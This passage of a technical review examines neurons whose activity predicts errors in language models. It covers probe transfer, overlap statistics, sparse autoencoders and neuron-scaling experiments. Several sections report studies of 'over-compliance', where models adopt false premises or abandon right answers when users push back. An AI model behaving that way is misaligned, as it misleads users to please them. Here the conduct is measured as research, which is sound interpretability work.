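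Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the probes transfer between law and science because both subjects need structured logical reasoning. These are also the only two subjects with multiple-choice tests of four or five options, so the probes may instead have learned which options the model picks when it is guessing.

Neurons respond to the form of a test, so differences between neurons could come merely from that form. Vaddi and Vaddi's argument that these differences must come from the model's internal computation therefore doesn't follow. One could check this directly by balancing each test set, so that every possible answer is equally common among right and wrong answers, and then repeating the transfers. If the scores below 0.5 rose to about 0.5, the confound would be the better explanation.

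Other work has found much cleaner reversals. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on the negated statements was close to zero. This is probably because early layers represent whether two things go together, such as Paris and France. A statement that pairs them is true if it says that Paris is in France, but false if it says that Paris is not in France. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both simple and negated statements.

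Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, whose questions come with a passage of text. The AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. They conclude that a score below chance means the signal is present but lies in a different direction. That seems right, but the score of 0.99 also suggests that HaluEval's right and wrong answers may differ in style.

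### Whether a fresh ranking picks the same neurons

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different neurons, but they compared neuron lists only across random seeds, not across subjects. Poor transfer between subjects is indirect evidence at best, since the same neurons with different weights would also transfer poorly.

Cavus and colleagues found that, in Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA's list of ten neurons shares four with BioASQ's list of eight and one with NQ-Open's list. The BioASQ and NQ-Open lists share none. Gemma's TriviaQA list also shares three neurons with the BioASQ list of MedGemma, a medical version of the same model. One neuron, (L16, N4146), is on Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ lists and on MedGemma's BioASQ list.

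An overlap of four neurons out of ten is better judged against the six or seven shared by lists from resampled versions of TriviaQA than against perfect agreement. The clearest case of transfer without overlap is the NQ-Open classifier, which scored 0.809 on BioASQ even though the lists for the two datasets share no neurons.

To test whether the overlaps could be luck, Cavus and colleagues used a hypergeometric test, which assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected. The L1 penalty's preference for large values already breaks that assumption. Some neurons also vary a lot between answers for reasons unrelated to errors, and these have more chances to match the labels. We can see how much this matters by supposing that the probe effectively chooses from a smaller pool:

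| Neurons that could be selected | Chance that lists of 10 and 8 share at least 4 | Chance that lists of 10 and 4 share at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 348,160 | 2 in 100 quadrillion | 1 in 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3 million | 4% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 35% |

The four neurons shared by TriviaQA and BioASQ are unlikely to be a coincidence, even with a pool of 100. The single neuron shared by TriviaQA and NQ-Open is weak evidence, because one match would occur fairly often by chance with a pool of 1,000.

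Two lists of neurons can overlap far more than the hypergeometric test predicts just because some neurons are active on all kinds of text. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of feed-forward neurons in each layer separately for maths, code and ordinary text. Of the neurons on any of the three lists, about 8.5% were on all three. If every neuron were equally likely to be selected, only about 0.003% would have been. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons for different subjects. In layer 5, the lists overlapped heavily for nearly every pair of subjects, while in layers 15 and 25 they overlapped heavily mainly for similar subjects.

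Refitting both probes to shuffled labels, as suggested earlier, would account for this, since shuffling the labels doesn't change how active each neuron is. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different baseline for 46 tasks. It compared the overlap between tasks in the same domain with the overlap between tasks in different domains, then shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times. Neurons that are important for every task raise both overlaps, so they can't create a difference between them. Three datasets are too few for this method, but Vaddi and Vaddi's six subjects in five models might be enough.

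A simpler comparison works for a ranking by individual scores, and it doesn't depend on which of two near-duplicate neurons a probe picks. The researcher takes the top 1,000 neurons from one dataset and computes their signed AUROCs on the other. If the ranking carries over, most of these AUROCs should stay above 0.5, and their average should be higher than that of other neurons with a similar spread in the same layers.

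### How far apart the datasets are

The three studies of H-neurons disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gao et al. and Cavus et al. tested transfer between sets of short factual questions with free-text answers. Vaddi and Vaddi tested transfer between tasks as different as recalling a fact and spotting a software flaw. They changed the subject, task and answer format at once, so we can't tell which change caused the drop in performance. They also didn't test transfer to a closely related dataset such as NQ-Open, so their results don't contradict the earlier ones.

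*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) covered both similar and dissimilar datasets. It trained probes on whole activation vectors for seven datasets in three models. Probes transferred between TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all contain general factual questions, but not between those datasets and maths. With an L1 penalty, the probes for TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30% of their selected vector entries, compared with under 15% for most other pairs. Transfer and overlap therefore both fell as the datasets became less alike. BioASQ fits this pattern less well, because Azizian and colleagues found it isolated from the trivia sets, while the H-neuron studies found moderate transfer to it.

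*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found something similar for the neurons that models need for particular tasks. The lists for different tasks had a Jaccard index of at most 0.19, except for two closely related science tests, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56.

Using the same prompt format for every subject can make transfer look better than it is. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to detect lies about geography, science or history and tested each probe on the other two subjects. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. But every subject used the same prompt template, and *Rift* acknowledges that a stricter test would change the format.

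How well a probe transfers to new questions also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* moved correctness probes between three question sets without refitting them, and measured how far each probe beat always guessing the more common label. The probes for Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of this margin on the other question sets, while those for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 1.7B did worse on average than always guessing the more common label. Refusals may explain some of the Llama probes' success. Llama refused 63% of the questions in one set and 32% in another, and nearly all its failures on the third set's questions about recent events were refusals. The paper labelled refusals as incorrect, so a probe that detected refusals would have transferred well.

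A general signal may exist even when transfer fails. When Cho and colleagues trained on several datasets and tested on a held-out one, the average AUROC rose from 0.394 to 0.806 for Mistral 7B and from 0.660 to 0.905 for Qwen2 7B. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) likewise found that a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of falsehood, while a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. Azizian and colleagues also left one dataset out of training, but their probes still did much worse on it. The results may differ because Azizian and colleagues used answers the models wrote, while Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers. Ranking neurons by the model's own errors is closer to the setting of Azizian and colleagues, where mixing datasets helped less.

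Training on another dataset can even help. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than probes trained on MMLU itself. A clean dataset from elsewhere can be a better source of neurons than a small or noisy target dataset.

### What a general ranking should survive

New questions from TriviaQA are enough for a claim about TriviaQA. Before calling a ranking general, a researcher should change one thing at a time:

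1. **The subject, with the format fixed.** Use short free-text questions about law, medicine and history, and drop refusals from all of them.
2. **The format, with the subject fixed.** Ask the same trivia questions as free text, as multiple choice and as true-or-false statements.
3. **The neurons' direction.** Report each neuron's signed AUROC on every dataset. A classifier with ten neurons may transfer because of two of them, and a neuron that changes sign between datasets is probably following a confound.
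4. **The comparison within questions.** Repeat the comparison of right and wrong answers to the same question on each new dataset, since difficulty can transfer as easily as error.
5. **The baselines.** Compare the neurons with equally many random ones, with a classifier that sees only the question text, and with one trained on the new dataset.

Each test set should have at least 500 right and 500 wrong answers, which gives a standard error of about 0.018 in the score. At that size, a transfer score of 0.563 would be clearly above chance, and a score of 0.45 would be a real reversal rather than an effect of small sample size. The procedure then needs repeating in another family of models. Neuron 4146 of layer 16 has no counterpart there, so the pattern of results has to recur rather than the same neuron.

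## Checking what the top-ranked neurons respond to and whether they affect answers

A neuron may separate wrong answers from right ones, even on new subjects, because it responds to something that usually accompanies mistakes. Reading the text that activates the neuron most can show what that is. Changing the neuron's activation while the model writes shows whether the neuron affects the answers.

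### Reading a neuron's activations on ordinary text

The questions used to rank neurons cover a narrow range of text. Trivia questions, for example, won't reveal that a neuron responds to closing brackets in computer code. The researcher should therefore run the model on several million tokens of web pages, books and code, and save the passages on which each shortlisted neuron is most active. Recording only the shortlisted neurons saves storage, because over 10 million tokens the activations of 100 neurons take up 4 gigabytes, while those of all 348,160 would take about 14 terabytes.

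A gated neuron can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones, and the two may occur on different kinds of text, so finding out what the neuron responds to requires reading the passages at both extremes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, lists each neuron with a sign, so that L23/N8079− means the negative side of neuron 8079 in layer 23.

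The researcher should also read passages on which the neuron's activation is about as high as it was on the wrong answers. If a neuron's activation reaches 8 on chemical formulas but stays between −0.2 and 1 on the trivia answers used to rank it, its rank depends entirely on small activations, which may have nothing to do with chemistry.

A description of a neuron needs testing on passages that weren't used to write it, because almost anyone can see a pattern in twenty passages. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues used descriptions from an earlier project. Researchers on that project had a language model write 20 descriptions of each neuron, then kept the one that best helped another model predict the neuron's activations.

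With an error ranking, one can also test a neuron's description by removing the answers that fit it and scoring the neuron again. The earlier neuron that is active only on the answer "Shakespeare" would drop from an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.50 without those answers, so they account for all of its ability to separate wrong answers from right ones.

### Neurons with several functions

Suppose a neuron responds both to obscure surnames and to closing brackets. On trivia, it is active on 300 of 1,000 wrong answers and 100 of 1,000 right ones, which gives it an AUROC of 0.60. On programming questions, it is active on nearly every answer, right or wrong, so its AUROC there is about 0.50. If surnames account for only 2% of its strong activations in ordinary text, "error neuron" is a poor name for it. Switching it off to improve trivia answers could also make the model worse at programming.

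Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which separately represented things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Most of these could not be seen in the activations of individual neurons, and a blinded human evaluator found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

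A sparse autoencoder learns such features by compressing nothing and instead *expanding* the activations. It turns a vector *x* from the model into a longer vector *f*, then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad x \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The *W*s are learned matrices, the *b*s are learned constants, and *g* sets most entries of *f* to zero. Each entry of *f* is one feature.

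If neurons mix concepts, a researcher might do better to rank autoencoder features instead. Only the columns of the table have to change. The autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B have eight times as many features as a token's vector has entries, or about a million over all 32 layers, compared with 458,752 neurons. Most features are exactly zero on most answers, so the tie correction matters much more than it does for neurons. The autoencoder also never rebuilds *x* exactly, and anything it leaves out can't appear in the ranking.

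### The dispute over how readable neurons are

Two pieces of work from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Arora and colleagues asked how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs in order to choose the right verb form, as in "The parents are". They kept the activations of a few units, replaced the others with their averages, and measured *m*, the logit of the right form minus the logit of the wrong one. Their measure of success was

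$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the result with every unit replaced and $m_{\text{full}}$ the result with none replaced. About 200 neurons were enough for a faithfulness close to 1, which is about as few as the number of sparse features needed. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the entries of the layer's output *h* instead of the activations *z*. Doing so takes about 100 times as many units.

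Arora and colleagues tested 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, changing L23/N8079− alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. But they chose their neurons by estimating each one's effect on the output, rather than by its correlation with a label. Their results show that some neurons are good places to intervene, but an error ranking may not find them.

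Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in the essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures come from a preliminary audit and are taken here from extracts on the blog thezvi. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's function spreads to related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

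Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, whereas Cammarata's 2023 project had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. With a sample of 500, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but the definition of "one main meaning" is a much larger source of uncertainty.

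IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that explaining some of what a neuron does guarantees a complete explanation. thezvi adds that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't directly comparable.

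This dispute matters less for an error ranking than one might expect. Even a neuron with a single clear meaning can be confounded, such as one that responds only to obscure names. If Cammarata is right, it is easier to tell that a neuron is confounded, because its strongest activations will make sense. A ranking may also turn up few neurons that respond to mistakes in general. One of Cammarata's example neurons responds to the sense of vindication when a bargain turns out better than the expensive alternative. If most neurons are that narrow, the top-ranked neurons will mostly respond to particular situations in which the model tends to go wrong.

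Sparse features haven't solved the problem either. The top feature in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's ranking had a very clear meaning, as it was active on "the keys", but its rank was an accident of the data.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a paper for a 2026 ICML workshop, Vicentino tested whether a feature could distinguish names that Qwen3.6-27B knows from names it doesn't. Not knowing a name is a likely cause of errors, but isn't itself an error. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a logistic regression on a neighbouring layer's whole vector and 0.859 for a difference-of-means probe. The 95% intervals for the feature (0.731 to 0.898) and the regression (0.823 to 0.941) overlap considerably, and Vicentino treats the two as statistically indistinguishable. Nearly matching a whole vector is a respectable result for a single feature, which is also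 easier to interpret, but the feature detected nothing that a simple probe would have missed.

### How to change a neuron and what to compare it with

The usual intervention multiplies the activations of a chosen set of neurons *S* by a factor α while the model writes its answer. The layer's output becomes

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{j \in S} z_j w_j$$

An α of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged and 3 triples them. Scaling only a few neurons changes the layer's output slightly. In a layer of 10,240 neurons whose outputs point in unrelated directions, a typical neuron's CETT is about 0.01. Switching off nine of them changes the layer's output by about 3% of its length, and tripling them changes it by about 6%.

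If a neuron's activation is always near 20, setting it to 0 gives the model a value that never normally occurs, and its answers may get worse for that reason alone. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this.

Almost any change might disturb the model, so the researcher should make the same change to an equal number of random neurons from the same layers, with similar CETTs. A sparse probe tends to select neurons with large values, and switching off a nearly inactive neuron has little effect, so comparison with an unmatched random set can make the top-ranked neurons look more important than they are. By the rule for shuffled labels, the researcher needs at least 19 random sets to get a p-value as low as 0.05.

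Cavus and colleagues suggest comparing the selected neurons with others that correlate strongly with them, a harder test that they haven't yet run. If the others have the same effect, the effect belongs to the whole group.

### Results on over-compliance

Gao and colleagues scaled the H-neurons of six models by factors from 0 to 3 and measured the effect on "over-compliance", the tendency to go along with a prompt at the expense of the truth. They recorded how often a model answered a question with a false premise (such as one about cats' feathers), adopted a false statement from a passage in the prompt, or gave up a right answer when the user doubted it.

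Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor, α. Averaged over all the paper's tests, it rose by about 3.0 percentage points per unit of α in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Exceptions included Gemma 3 4B, which at first gave up more of its right answers as α increased, then fewer. Gao and colleagues compared the effects of different scaling factors on H-neurons but not the effects of scaling random neurons, so their curves don't show how much of the change is specific to H-neurons.

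Nguyen made that comparison in a replication on Gemma 3 4B. The *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* reports results on 1,000 FaithEval questions, each with a passage that contradicts established knowledge. Nguyen told the model to rely on its own knowledge in such cases. Tripling the activations of the 38 selected neurons raised the share of answers that followed the passage by 4.5 points (95% interval 2.9 to 6.1), while doing the same to random sets of 38 neurons had almost no effect. On questions with false premises, compliance rose by 1.6 points per unit of α.

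The effect on FaithEval came from 138 of the 1,000 questions. The answers to the other 862 stayed the same at every scaling factor. As α rose, about 94 of the 138 answers switched to following the passage and 32 switched away from it. The neurons seem to affect whether the model follows the passage, but the direction varies between questions.

Nguyen also found a scoring problem. A different prompt asked the model for the text of its answer, but the scoring program looked for an option letter. As α rose to 3, the number of answers the program couldn't read grew from 9 to 150, and compliance appeared to be only 63.6%. Matching the text of the answers gave 72.1%. It is important to read some of the outputs when scaling neurons, because a change in format can easily be mistaken for a change in belief.

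### Results on right and wrong answers

Tests of whether these neurons affect factual errors have been much less encouraging. Here are the changes in percentage points when researchers switched neurons off:

| Study | Outcome | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi, three models | Wrong answers in six subjects | +0.2 | about 0 |
| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | Right answers to trivia questions | −2.4 | −1.4 |
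| Cavus and colleagues, MedGemma 4B | Right answers to biomedical questions | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | Correct titles in references | +6.5 | −16.4 |

Vaddi and Vaddi tested 200 questions per subject in each model. Switching off the selected neurons raised the error rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about 7 more wrong answers in 3,600. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.002, so an average effect of even one percentage point is unlikely. Tripling the neurons had no clear effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-neurons are diagnostic markers of errors but are not sufficient to control them. But intervening on random neurons also changed almost nothing, so the intervention may have been too weak to alter many answers.

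Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their test compares changing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged. In Gemma 3 4B, the difference between the selected and random neurons is 1.0 percentage point, or five questions in 500. If 5% of answers were right in one condition and wrong in the other, the standard error of that difference would also be 1.0 point.

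Cavus and colleagues' results for MedGemma weaken the case further, because intervening on random neurons changed accuracy more than intervening on the selected ones. They also point out that they didn't test the model's other abilities, so general damage to the model could explain the falls in accuracy.

Vankadaru and colleagues' probes detected wrong answers to medical questions well in four models, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Yet changing the selected neurons moved the models' output by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096, and none of the 16 combinations of model and data set showed a significant advantage over the controls. Stronger interventions didn't help. An effect in some settings remains possible, because these experiments changed only one layer at a time and several of the test sets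 had fewer than 50 wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues are the exception. When they switched off the 224 neurons that best predicted false titles, the share of correct titles in the model's references rose from 76.3% to 82.8%. Switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so each gain is little more than one standard error. Switching off the publication-year neurons slightly lowered the accuracy of the years, from 48.5% to 46.5%, while switching off the title neurons raised it to 54.5%.

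It is also surprising that switching off so few random neurons out of nearly 1.8 million lowered title accuracy by 16 points in this study. A drop that large makes the selected neurons look better by comparison. Across the five parts of a reference, the selected neurons' advantage over random ones had a p-value of 0.062.

Chen and colleagues regard amplification as their clearest evidence of a causal link. Quadrupling the title neurons cut correct titles to 4.7%, but it also cut correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers) from 54.6% to 2.4%. This looks more like general damage than a push towards false titles. Their random control only switched neurons off, so it can't show whether amplifying random neurons would do similar damage. Quadrupling the author neurons had a more specific effect, halving correct author lists while lowering correct titles by only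 6 points.

### Why a neuron can predict errors without causing them

These results are consistent with the good detection scores because, as Antverg and Belinkov point out, the information a model encodes is distinct from the information it uses. There are several ways a neuron's activity can accompany errors without causing them.

Switching off neurons that predict an error may not change the answer, because many other neurons can have the same effect. Suppose the model scores a wrong answer 2 logits above the right one, and 1,000 neurons with similar activations each contribute 0.002 of that gap. Any of them can help to predict the error, but switching off ten only lowers the gap to 1.98, so the model still gives the same wrong answer.

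The error signal does seem to be this redundant, since a few hundred random neurons carried about as much of it as the selected ones in the study by Vankadaru and colleagues. If redundancy is the explanation, switching off the top 100 or 1,000 neurons should have a larger effect than switching off the top ten, and still a larger effect than switching off the same number of random neurons.

The neuron may also activate too late to affect the answer, since an activation at the end of an answer can affect only the text that follows. If the neuron makes the model hedge or correct itself, switching it off will make the answers worse. Switching off the entropy neuron that Stolfo and colleagues found to protect GPT-2 against confident mistakes would have this effect.

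A top-ranked neuron and the model's errors may share a cause. For example, when a question is about an obscure person, a neuron for obscure names becomes active, and the model answers wrong because it never learned the fact. Switching off the neuron doesn't teach the model the fact. At most, the model might stop guessing, which would increase refusals but not right answers.

### The choice of outcome

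This last possibility may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Gao and colleagues think that H-neurons drive a general tendency to comply, of which guessing is one form. If so, a test that counts only right answers could easily miss the effect or even reverse it. Suppose that switching off some neurons makes a model more cautious:

| Out of 1,000 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
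| Right | 500 | 480 |
| Wrong | 450 | 370 |
| Refused | 50 | 150 |
| Right, as a share of all answers | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 52.6% | 56.5% |

The model makes 80 fewer false statements, but its accuracy falls by 2 points. Cavus and colleagues count refusals as incorrect, so they would have recorded this change as a loss. The small fall in accuracy they report therefore fits what Gao and colleagues propose, but it fits general damage to the model equally well. Most of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks ask the model to choose from a fixed set of answers, so they can reveal little about whether it has become more cautious.

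For the same reason, the rise in compliance doesn't establish that H-neurons cause factual errors. Following a false passage and misremembering a fact are different failures. A neuron could make the model rely more on the prompt yet have no effect when the prompt contains only a question.

Vicentino shows that relying on a single outcome can be badly misleading. Steering the best feature had no effect on when the model refused. Switching off 200 features, about 0.3% of the total, made the model invent more answers. On names it knew, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to zero. Before the answers were checked, this had looked like a way to control when the model admits ignorance, because the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of switching off 200 random features.

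An intervention study should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, along with a test of some unrelated ability. It also needs more questions than most of these studies used. If 5% of answers differ between the selected and random conditions, detecting a one-percentage-point difference 80% of the time takes about 3,900 questions. None of these should have been used to choose the neurons, because the chosen neurons may affect answers to those questions more than answers to others.
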